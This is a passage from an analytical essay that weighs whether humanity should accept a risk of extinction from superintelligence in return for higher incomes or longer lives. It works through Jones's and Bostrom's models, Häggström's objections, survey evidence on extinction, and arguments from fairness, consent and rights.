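The best stopping point comes much sooner with steeper curvature. At curvature 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is about 4%. At curvature 3, the best plan stops after 2.4 years with a total risk of 2%. The result also depends heavily on the invented risk figure. If the AI carries a 2% risk each year, it is worth running only while v is below 5. Since v is already 6, nobody should start it, even under log utility.

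In his second model, Jones considers a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk at which adopting the AI would still leave people better off in expectation.

| Curvature | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes income infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
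|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Under exact log utility, infinite income would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with curvatures above 1. The implication is a good reason to distrust log utility at incomes nobody has ever had, but a weaker objection to using it for a tenfold rise, since Americans are already about 18 times richer than they were in 1870. A defender of the one-in-ten case can therefore reasonably appeal to log utility, but has to explain why a lower curvature is right when a slightly higher one reverses the conclusion.

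### Why longer lives change the answer

The last column of that table assumes a halved death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Even at curvature 3, this raises the justified risk from 1.9% to 26.5%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra cars do once a person already has several.

With 1% discounting and a 1% death rate, all of a person's future years are worth 1/0.02 = 50 years now. If the death rate falls to 0.5%, they are worth 1/0.015, or about 67. Longer lives alone therefore justify a risk of death of about 25%, which would bring the 67 years back down to 50. Higher incomes add only a few percentage points when curvature is 2 or 3.

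The one-in-ten case includes only higher incomes, not medical gains. If the machines also halved the survivors' death rate, a 10% risk would be well within the limit at every curvature in the table. The strongest calculation for accepting the risk therefore depends on medical gains, and someone who defends the deaths as necessary for economic progress is relying on the weaker one. To use the medical argument instead, they would have to show that the machines would provide the medicine and that people could not get it more safely.

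Caring about future people can raise or lower the limit. In Jones's case where AI makes income infinite but doesn't lengthen lives, discounting the future less lowers the limit at curvature 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lives lost to extinction count for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit instead rises to 91%, because the longer lives of all future generations count for more too. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts anything. Doubling their lifespan doubles the total years lived, so a planner who counts only that total should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

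But these results assume that people must either take the risk now or never have longer lives. If researchers could double lifespans safely a century later, waiting would deprive only the people of that century, who are a tiny share of everyone in a very long future. A planner who cared equally about all generations should then refuse a risk of even 1%. Jones acknowledges this limitation, writing that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further.

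### Paying to reduce the risk

People can also spend money to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

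*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, is less favourable to taking the risk than Jones's log result. They compare scenarios from extinction to great abundance by how well off a typical person would be. They find that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety, and that in some cases this person would prefer that nobody develop the technology at all. The risk this person would tolerate is far below one in three.

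The same reasoning applies to the one-in-ten case. At curvature 2, a year is worth 6.8 to a survivor with five times her present income and 6.9 to one with ten times. Giving up half of the new income would therefore be worthwhile even if it only reduced the risk of death from 10% to 8.7%. Under log utility, it would have to reduce the risk to 1.8%. So even someone who thinks the bargain is better than nothing should first ask how much of the gain could be traded for more safety.

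### Where 97% comes from

Bostrom's 2026 calculation leaves income aside and counts years of life for people now alive. He puts their average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He then supposes that superintelligence would provide treatments that keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and 1/0.0007 is about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a risk x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

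(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Bostrom told a reader that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. A larger number would make little difference to the limit, which is already close to 100%, but a smaller one could lower it considerably. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Even so, by this measure, adding four and a half years to the average life would justify a 10% risk of death, because (1 − 0.1) × 44.5 is just over 40.

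Bostrom also gives a general formula that allows for better lives as well as longer ones. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year before and after, a launch is worthwhile when:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

The one-in-ten case fits this formula if the death rate is unchanged. At curvature 2, a tenfold income makes a year 6.9/6 = 1.15 times as good, and 1 − 1/1.15 gives the same 13% as before. The two calculations therefore compare gains with risks in the same way. Bostrom's 97% is much higher than most of Jones's figures because Bostrom assumes 35 times as many years and initially gives them all equal weight.

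The limit depends heavily on both assumptions. If each later year counts 3% less than the one before, the 40 years are worth about 18 years now, and the 1,400 years about 33. The limit then falls from 97% to 44%.

### What waiting does to the result

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it, but people could also launch it later, when it is safer. Bostrom therefore calculates how long they should wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Waiting has a downside in his model, because 2.5% of people die each year and would miss the longer lives that superintelligence would bring.

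Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research lowers it by a tenth of its value each year. In the first year of waiting, the risk falls by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die that year, and they would have had an 80% chance of surviving a launch, so waiting also lowers the average chance of survival by about 2 points. The two effects almost cancel out, and the best launch date is only eight months away. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of research lowers it by about 5 points, and the people who die while waiting would have had only a 50% chance of surviving a launch, so the best wait is over nine years.

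The table shows how other assumptions change the wait. In every row the risk falls by 10% a year, and each row adds one assumption to the row above.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count 3% less each year | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
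| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years lose value | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait before launch because most of the gain lies centuries away, while death at launch would come immediately. A better life after launch shortens the wait because people live worse lives until then. If extra years are worth less, people have more reason to protect the years they already expect, so they should wait longer.

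In the last row Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, taken from studies of how people value different lengths of life. This curvature is mild, though it applies to years and is not comparable with Jones's curvature for income. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. A person with a curvature of 0.26 would also refuse, but she would accept if the chance of death were 40% or less. Many people would surely still refuse. Studies of ordinary lifespans are also weak evidence of how anyone would value her nine-hundredth year.

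Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who is badly off, usually favors a shorter wait. According to Bostrom, the old, sick and poor are the people who should want an early launch. But the result depends on who counts as badly off. Some people think a life is full at about 70 and later years add little. On that view, the young have the most to lose, because a failed launch could deprive them of a full life, so waiting longer is better.

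Bostrom rejects the idea that a person has had a full life by 70. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, even in poor health. But prioritarianism supports an early launch only if the poor and sick would receive the treatments.

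Progress in medicine without superintelligence would also justify waiting. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait for a safer launch than during a ten-year wait now. A reader objected that he never estimates how likely such progress is, although it could change his conclusion. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but gave no number. The objection is fair, because in his simplest model the only harm from waiting is that people die before the launch, and better medicine could prevent many of those deaths. His fuller models also count the delay to a better life, so waiting can be harmful even if nobody dies.

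### Launching at a risk of 32%

A reader who rebuilt Bostrom's model found that the best launch date often comes while the risk is still very high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date in the model is about nine years away, when the risk is 32%. People alive today could expect to live another 774 years on average. Waiting a few more decades would bring the risk close to zero, but too many people alive today would die before the launch.

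The reason is visible in Bostrom's equations. If r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, the risk at the best launch date is:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The starting risk does not appear in this formula. It affects how long people should wait, but if waiting is worthwhile at all, the level of risk at which they should launch depends only on how fast research proceeds compared with how fast people die. That level is about 3% if research halves the risk every year, about 19% if research reduces it by 10% a year, and 69% at 1% a year. Slow progress in safety therefore leads to a more dangerous launch, because people who are dying anyway gain too little by waiting. The same reader used the model to find a mistake in one of the paper's tables, which lists a wait of 14.3 years that should be about 31.4.

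He also worried that the advice to wait might be renewed every year, so that people would never launch. For example, the model might give a wait of three years, then give three years again when people reran it a year later, counting only those then alive. This does not happen in Bostrom's simple model as long as the risk falls as expected, because each year of waiting takes a year off the remaining wait. But if research kept falling short of the forecast, people could keep postponing the launch in the hope that next year would be better.

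Bostrom describes two other ways this might happen. People fear immediate dangers much more than distant ones, so they may keep delaying, like a swimmer who puts off getting into cold water. And if the decision always lies with people who are neither old nor sick, each new group of leaders may have its own reasons for delay. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement, but a single dominant developer or an international body might keep delaying.

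### Häggström's criticism

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper reckless. He objects that it counts only people alive today, and considers their well-being but ignores most of their other preferences, including any concern for future generations. If you asked average people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would outweigh the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects that most would dismiss the question as absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He also objects that the paper does not discuss consent.

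Häggström anticipates the defence that Bostrom is only working out what one moral view implies. He calls the paragraph where Bostrom limits the scope of the analysis "a kind of deniability clause", and holds him responsible for choosing to publish this calculation now and leave the one about future generations for later.

Bostrom has replied to similar criticism from other readers. He says that caring about one's children is a reason to launch later, but caring about one's parents is a reason to launch sooner. He accepts that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he set aside and may never write. He also argues that the consequences of a choice are worth calculating regardless of who should make it.

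The reply about parents and children does not answer Häggström, because everyone in it is already alive. His own prediction about average people is a guess, and laughing at a question does not answer it. But his prediction is closer to Jones's results for higher incomes, where the limits at curvatures 2 and 3 are 4.9% and 1.9%, than to Bostrom's 97%. A method that starts from what people will pay to avoid danger at least partly reflects their actual preferences.

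The reader who rebuilt the model also supposed that people cared a little about future generations, enough to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for a safer launch. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, which would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Their remaining life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008. This result weakens the case for an early launch more than any objection to the 1,400-year figure does, because it relies on Bostrom's model and requires only a modest sacrifice. Counting future people as fully as those now alive would favour a much longer wait.

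### When an average hides who gains

The calculations so far assume that everyone who survives gets the same gain. Another reader of Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, which would justify a risk of only about one in 80,000.

A less extreme division is more misleading. Suppose that one person in ten gets 1,400 years and everyone else still has 40. The average is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, which by Bostrom's formula justifies a risk of up to 77%. But nine people in ten would run that risk without gaining any years of life.

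The same problem arises with incomes. The survivors' average income would also rise tenfold if one in ten of them had their income multiplied by 91 and the rest gained nothing. For someone who doesn't know beforehand which group she would be in, the highest justified risk then falls from 13.0% to 1.6% at curvature 2, and from 27.7% to 7.0% under log utility. So even log utility, the formula most favourable to the bargain, would no longer justify one death in ten.

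## Comparing a chance that everyone dies with the certain death of some

A 10% chance that all 8.2 billion people die and the certain death of 820 million have the same expected number of deaths:

0.1 × 8.2 billion = 820 million

If machines pick the 820 million at random, each person also faces the same 10% risk either way. Calculations of the highest justified risk use only that personal risk, so they give the same answer in both cases. Someone with a curvature of 2, who would accept up to a 13% risk of death for a tenfold income, should accept both. But in one case there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that no human is ever born again, while in the other 820 million people are certain to die and 7.38 billion survive.

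In a footnote to the conclusions of his 2026 paper, Bostrom treats a chance that everyone dies as interchangeable with the certain death of some people. His risk figure is the probability that AI causes human extinction, but he adds in the footnote that it could more generally stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. A reader based an objection to the whole paper on that footnote.

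### The two deals

The reader took the 97% limit from Bostrom's simplest model and replaced the risk with a certainty. Suppose someone could give 3% of humanity 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. At today's population, about 7.95 billion people would die and 246 million would survive. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so by this measure the killing would be an improvement. The reader expected people to find it overwhelmingly reprehensible, and argued as follows.

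1. If only people now alive count, as in Bostrom's model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as the certain killing of 97%.
2. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the chance of extinction worse, because after the certain killing the survivors could have children and rebuild.
3. The certain killing is plainly horrible.
4. The 97% chance of extinction is therefore no better.

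He would adjust the killing to meet objections. If it seems unfair that some people face more risk than others, the killers can choose at random. If it seems cruel to separate families, they can choose whole clusters of relatives and friends. The survivors can also have every other benefit that superintelligence would bring. After these changes, the deal still kills 97% of people to benefit 3%. The reader concluded that only two kinds of people could support the gamble on extinction: those who care only about themselves, and those who would also support the killing.

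The same argument applies to Bostrom's more elaborate models, with a lower figure in place of 97%. If launching is optimal in one of them at a 32% risk that everyone dies, 2.6 billion people are certain to die in the matching deal.

Bostrom denied that his model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable, and he made two other replies. He wrote that there may be reasons to regard killing a random part of humanity differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences were the same on every measure. He also pointed out that a random draw gives people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes. Some egalitarians object to unequal outcomes too, especially when they don't depend on people's own efforts and choices. The reader admitted that he had neglected this, but didn't think it undermined his argument.

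### Whether the horror carries over

Bostrom's reply about killing has some force. Suppose a vaccine saves many lives but kills one recipient in a million. Giving it to everyone would kill about 8,200 people, and health authorities might rightly go ahead. Shooting 8,200 people at random for the same medical benefit would be mass murder. The deaths and benefits are the same in both cases, so the horror of the shooting must come from the act itself. If the horror of killing 97% of humanity also came only from the act, we couldn't use it to judge a gamble in which nobody sets out to kill anyone.

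We can test whether deliberate killing explains the horror by taking it out of the deal. Suppose a company knows its superintelligence will give off a by-product that kills 97% of people. The company doesn't want anyone to die, but it launches because the other 3% will live for 1,400 years. This version, like Bostrom's gamble, only involves going ahead with the technology, yet the launch still seems monstrous. Killing people may be morally different from letting them die, but most of the horror here comes from the number of deaths and from the company imposing them for other people's benefit.

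The remaining difference is between deaths that the company knows will happen and deaths that it can hope to avoid. Hope is hardly an excuse in the 97% gamble, where the chance that nobody dies is only 3%. It is a better excuse at a risk of 10%, when the developers will probably kill no one. But drunk drivers also hope to get home without hitting anybody, and they are wrong to take the risk even though they usually succeed.

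Bostrom's point about unequal outcomes does more damage. The reader uses concern for future people to break a tie, and there is a tie only if nothing else separates the two deals. If it is bad in itself that some people die while others prosper, the certain killing starts out behind. For the one-in-ten case, let F be the value of the future that extinction would cancel, and let I be the badness of the unequal outcome, both measured in present lives. The total losses are then:

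10% chance that everyone dies: 820 million + 0.1 × F

Certain death of 820 million: 820 million + I

The chance of extinction is worse if 0.1 × F is greater than I. The reader's claim that even slight concern for the future is enough assumes that I is zero.

### How people compare extinction with near-extinction

Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. This comparison is a way of asking how large F is. At today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and extinction would kill another 82 million. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that going from the 99% war to extinction is the greater loss must value the lost future at more than about 8 billion present lives. Schubert (2018) explained in a talk that Parfit expected most people to disagree, because they would focus on the individuals who die and suffer.

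Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this guess. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and the nuclear wars with unspecified catastrophes, and they lowered the deaths in the smaller catastrophe from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Large majorities ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, and these participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

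Other participants answered altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras instead of people, and in another they made people sterile. In a third, participants were reminded of the long-term consequences. In the last, they were told that humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless it died out, though if 80% had died, a period of recovery would come first.

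| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

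The figures are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad. The British sample had 1,251 people, the American 855, the student 196 and the last group 71. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people feel strongly for the victims and tend to overlook the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterility versions give people less reason to focus on the immediate deaths, although the effect of sterility in the American sample was too small to rule out chance. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to call extinction uniquely bad, so careful thought might lead people towards Parfit's view. The version promising a wonderful future is weaker evidence for this because it guarantees recovery and perfection. It shows that people would value a perfect future, but not how much they value the one they expect.

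The majority's answer to the basic question does not refute the argument from the two deals. An 80% catastrophe kills 6.56 billion people, and extinction kills another 1.64 billion. A participant who counted lives should therefore call extinction uniquely bad only if she valued the lost future at more than the difference, 4.92 billion lives. If she valued it at one billion, she would agree with the majority. She would also find a 10% chance of extinction, an expected loss equivalent to 920 million lives, worse than 820 million certain deaths, provided that unequal outcomes didn't trouble her.

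Most people seem to give the future some weight. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which more than two thirds of American and Chinese respondents said that extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations, neither of which is captured by counting present people's life expectancy.

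But participants gave only limited weight to preventing extinction. Americans ranked reducing the risk sixth among eight public issues, behind healthcare and law and order. The median American said that the chance of extinction this century would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. By that standard, a 10% chance that everyone dies would not make prevention the highest priority. These thresholds are not very stable. In a later experiment, participants who first considered a risk to a city of one million people gave a median threshold of 9.5% instead of 20%, yet they ranked extinction no higher against other issues than before.

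### Judging by chances or by results

How much the unequal outcome matters depends partly on whether we judge a gamble ex ante or ex post. Judging ex ante means starting from each person's chances beforehand, while judging ex post means assessing how everyone would fare in each possible outcome and then weighting those assessments by probability. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, similarly distinguish a fair process from a fair distribution of the eventual deaths.

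The difference is easiest to see with three people and three equally likely states of the world, a set-up that Bovens (2014) uses in *Evaluating risky prospects*. The names here are invented.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Chance of death beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared risk | All three die | Nobody dies | Nobody dies | One in three for each person |
| Lottery | Ann dies | Bob dies | Carla dies | One in three for each person |
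| Known victim | Ann dies | Ann dies | Ann dies | Certain for Ann, none for the others |

Every prospect has one expected death. A utilitarian, who adds up expected welfare and ignores its distribution, is indifferent between them. Ex ante, the shared risk and the lottery are alike, and only the known victim has a special complaint. Ex post, the lottery is like the known-victim case, because one person dies and two live in every outcome. The shared risk differs from both because everyone might die, but nobody prospers while a neighbour dies.

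Those two features pull in opposite directions. Bovens measures the pull by averaging the square roots of the values involved and squaring the result, which gives extra weight to the worst-off people or the worst outcomes. In the one-in-ten case, let a survivor's life count as 1 and death as 0. An evaluator who wants to avoid catastrophes applies the square roots to the average welfare in each possible outcome:

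10% chance that everyone dies: (0.1 × √0 + 0.9 × √1)² = 0.81

Certain death of 820 million: (√0.9)² = 0.90

An evaluator who dislikes unequal outcomes applies the formula to the people within each outcome. The certain deaths now score 0.81, because a tenth of people have 0 and the rest have 1, while the chance of extinction scores 0.90, because everyone always shares the same fate. These are the earlier two scores in reverse order, so the formula can't settle which way to apply it. Bovens suggests that people may care more about avoiding catastrophe if the worst outcome is death, and more about inequality if it is losing money. The one-in-ten case involves both death and money, since the survivors grow rich while the others die.

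### When fairness makes disasters larger

Spreading a risk fairly can make a large disaster more likely. Suppose that one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. If they each face an independent 50% risk instead, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a 25% chance that both die. Someone who fears catastrophes would therefore choose the certain death over the equal risks. Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that any way of valuing numbers of deaths that favours an equal spread of risk must also favour gambling with the death toll, and so conflicts with aversion to catastrophe.

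In the one-in-ten case, an evaluator who followed this rule would prefer a 10% chance of extinction to 820 million certain deaths, supposedly because the gamble is fairer. But if machines choose the 820 million at random, everyone already faces the same 10% risk, so the gamble is no fairer. The evaluator misses this by considering only the number of deaths, which is the same whether the machines choose their victims at random or from a list of enemies.

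*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* adds that Keeney's proof assumes independent risks and so has limited relevance to real catastrophes. If 8.2 billion people each faced an independent 10% risk of death, between 819.9 and 820.1 million would almost certainly die. Extinction is a serious possibility only if a single cause, such as one superintelligence, threatens everyone at once.

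*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, an early test of Keeney's idea, compared the certain loss of one unidentified life in a population with a small independent risk to every member, set so that one death was expected. The results suggested that most people fear catastrophe more than they want risks spread equally. Preferences about a single expected death may not carry over to 820 million deaths, but they are consistent with the reader's view that the certain deaths are the lesser evil.

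### Fleurbaey's case for judging results

In *Assessing risky social situations*, the economist Fleurbaey (2009) argues that looking only at people's chances can lead to absurd conclusions. He imagines a climate change with two possible outcomes. In one, people near the poles gain and people near the equator suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Either way, the distribution of welfare ends up much worse than before. But each person's expected welfare need not fall, because anyone could gain. An evaluator who considers only whether people have good and equal chances would call the change harmless while knowing that its result will be bad.

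Fleurbaey shows what is wrong with this by imagining an all-knowing being who shares our values. If we would reject every result an option could produce, we already know this being would tell us to reject the option, so we should do so without waiting for more information. With the random killing of 820 million people, we don't know who will die, but we know how many will and that the survivors will get richer. Someone who would refuse that result whoever the victims were should refuse the lottery, even if each person beforehand would accept a 10% risk of death for ten times the income.

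The argument has less force against a 10% chance that everyone dies. An all-knowing being would tell us to stop if the launch was going to kill everyone, but might tell us to go ahead if it wasn't. When everyone shares the same fate whatever happens, Fleurbaey would follow individual preferences. He reasons that the population is then like one person taking a risk, and that we should respect a gamble each member expects to gain from. His approach therefore treats the two cases in Bostrom's footnote differently. Everyone's willingness to run a 10% risk can justify a risk they all share, but it need not justify the certain death of a tenth of them.

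One objection to judging only by results is that it ignores the value of a fair chance. The economist Peter Diamond made this point with a prize that could go either to one chosen person or to the winner of a coin toss. The final distribution is the same, but the toss seems fairer. A killing lottery likewise seems less unjust than a decision to kill the poor. Fleurbaey answers that having had a fair chance can count as part of how well a person's life went. This seems reasonable, and it makes the lottery better than killing the poor, though neither is good.

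With Bovens's square roots, Fleurbaey's method gives a score of 0.90 to the chance of extinction and 0.81 to the certain deaths, so the chance of extinction ranks as the better option. Fleurbaey suspects that people who recoil from such a risk are worried about later generations, who might never exist after the catastrophe. His model leaves this worry out because its population is fixed. The test of Keeney's idea suggests that the worry isn't the whole explanation, since a single expected death does not endanger later generations. But the worry is justified for extinction, so we have to add the loss of later generations to his result.

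The gap between 0.90 and 0.81, multiplied by 8.2 billion people, gives I a value of about 738 million lives. The chance of extinction is therefore worse than the certain deaths if the lost future is worth more than 7.4 billion lives. The square root represents only one possible degree of concern about inequality. The most extreme degree would score the certain deaths at 0, which raises the threshold to about 74 billion lives. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Someone who accepted that estimate would still find the chance of extinction worse if they gave each future person a hundred-thousandth of the weight of a present one.

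So the reader is mostly right about future people, but wrong that any concern for them is enough. The concern for each person can be very slight if the future is likely to be enormous, but it has to add up to billions of lives. Whether the survivors would have a future also matters, and they would have one only if the killing stopped.

### From "not extinction" to "tolerable"

Someone who has learned that 820 million certain deaths are better than a 10% chance of extinction may start to see those deaths as tolerable. Parfit's comparison can have the same effect, although a war that kills 99% of people is no less terrible because extinction is ranked as far worse.

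The certain death of one person in ten is better than a gamble on extinction, but that is a reason to choose it only if the gamble is the alternative. Anyone who defends the one-in-ten case has to compare it with a world in which machines kill nobody and incomes keep growing by a few percent a year. Humanity survives in that world too, with 820 million more people, so its survival is not an advantage of the one-in-ten case.

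Bostrom's footnote makes a related mistake easy. If the expected fraction killed can replace the probability of extinction, a reader might treat the highest risk a person would accept for her own benefit as the fraction of other people it is permissible to kill. At curvature 2, a person would accept up to a 13% risk of death for a tenfold income, and applying that limit to the whole population would allow about 1.07 billion deaths. But the limit was calculated by weighing one person's life against her own income, so it doesn't show what she may do to a billion others.

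The same confusion can affect safety promises. A laboratory that promises to keep the chance of human extinction below one in a million could keep that promise even if an accident killed 820 million people.

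## Testing the bargain against consent, rights and fairness

Suppose that in the one-in-ten case a tenfold income outweighs a 10% risk of death, humanity's future is secure, and no slower route leads to the same riches. Many people would still refuse the bargain, because someone would be risking other people's lives without asking them, and those who died would get nothing in return. A larger gain does not by itself answer these objections, but each has a serious reply, and some of the replies defeat the simplest version of the objection.

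### Surgery and Russian roulette

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that governments neglect their duty if they let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). With one bullet in six chambers, a player has a 17% chance of dying. Russell's complaint is that the companies, unlike an ordinary player, are risking everyone else's lives as well as their own.

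Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, in which someone who refuses to play goes home unharmed. He prefers to compare developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart patient who can otherwise expect to live only a few more months. Without superintelligence, he writes, 170,000 people will go on dying every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

He is right that refusing is not safe. But the comparison assumes a single patient who both runs the risk and receives the extra years, whereas humanity is made up of many people who face different risks. A healthy woman of 20 has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying this year. Heart surgery that might save her grandfather could kill her, so nobody would operate on the whole family just because he needs it.

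The surgery comparison fits the one-in-ten case especially badly because the survivors get money, which does not treat anything they are dying of. The case is closer to Russian roulette with a ten-chamber revolver and a cash prize, where the organiser forces everybody to play.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes another comparison. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge starts to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström concedes that a new AI model may do far more good than saving five minutes, but thinks the number of lives at stake grows by even more. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model. The taxi driver also asks his passengers before taking the risk, whereas AI developers don't ask the people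 they put at risk.

### Who could agree to it

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient understands the risks and is free to refuse. Applying this rule to a technology that endangers everyone would give each of 8.2 billion people a veto, and someone would certainly use it. Häggström accepts that the rule would amount to a ban and would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people rich. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that anything less than a right to opt out should not be called informed consent.

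Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later criticism of Bostrom, he says that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He considers the objection that people are confused about their own interests and would want an early launch if they thought clearly. He calls this paternalism, and does not favour it when it means taking a 95% risk of killing everyone for a chance to give them long lives.

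A vote would be much better than a decision by a few executives. If the victims of the one-in-ten case are random, each voter is at least deciding about a risk to her own life. But a majority in favor would also impose that risk on everybody who voted against it, and on children, who cannot vote and make up about 30% of the world's people.

A defender of the bargain might appeal to hypothetical consent instead, arguing that informed, reasonable people would agree to it. Doctors rely on something similar when they operate on an unconscious accident victim, but they do so because they can't ask her, and they wait until she wakes up if the operation can be delayed. Most of the people the bargain would affect can be asked, so the doctors' justification doesn't apply to them.

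The philosopher John Rawls gave hypothetical agreement a larger role. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average welfare. If so, they would accept the one-in-ten case whenever the expected gain was large enough, and their agreement would add nothing to the calculation. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. By that rule they would refuse, since the worst position in the one-in-ten case is death. The answer therefore depends on how cautious we imagine these people to be. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. His objection is especially strong here because people might lose their lives.

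The best reply to the demand for consent is that refusing to launch superintelligence also imposes deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, so deaths from all causes reach 820 million in just over 13 years. A man dying of cancer, who never agreed to wait for safer machines, could ask why delaying superintelligence doesn't require everyone's consent if launching it does.

The reply shows that neither choice could win unanimous agreement, but it doesn't make the two morally equivalent, because a surgeon needs permission to operate on someone but not to leave her alone. A delay could still wrong the dying man if the treatment affected only people who wanted it, and a government that banned such a treatment would owe him a very good reason. Here the government has one, since the treatment might kill his neighbours. In the one-in-ten case, the delay would cost him only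 money.

### Rights, and growth within their limits

Rawls also explains why it is a mistake to treat humanity as a single patient. A person can sensibly endure a painful hour at the dentist because she is the one who will be free of toothache. Rawls argues that utilitarianism extends this reasoning from one person to a whole society, and so does not take seriously the distinction between persons. Because of this distinction, which philosophers call the separateness of persons, a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another as a later gain to the same person can.

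In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick concludes that rights are "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, rather than goals to maximise. Someone whose goal was to minimise murders might murder one innocent person to prevent two other murders, but a side constraint forbids this. It also forbids killing 820 million people to enrich everyone else, whether incomes rise tenfold or a thousandfold.

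This view has difficulty with risk. If my right not to be killed covered even a one-in-a-billion chance of death, it would forbid driving, but if it excluded small risks, people could impose any risk they chose to call small. Nozick raised this problem himself and found no clear line between permissible and impermissible risks. We therefore cannot determine from rights alone whether a laboratory may run a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. The answer is clearer in the case where one person in ten is certain to die, which means 820 million deaths.

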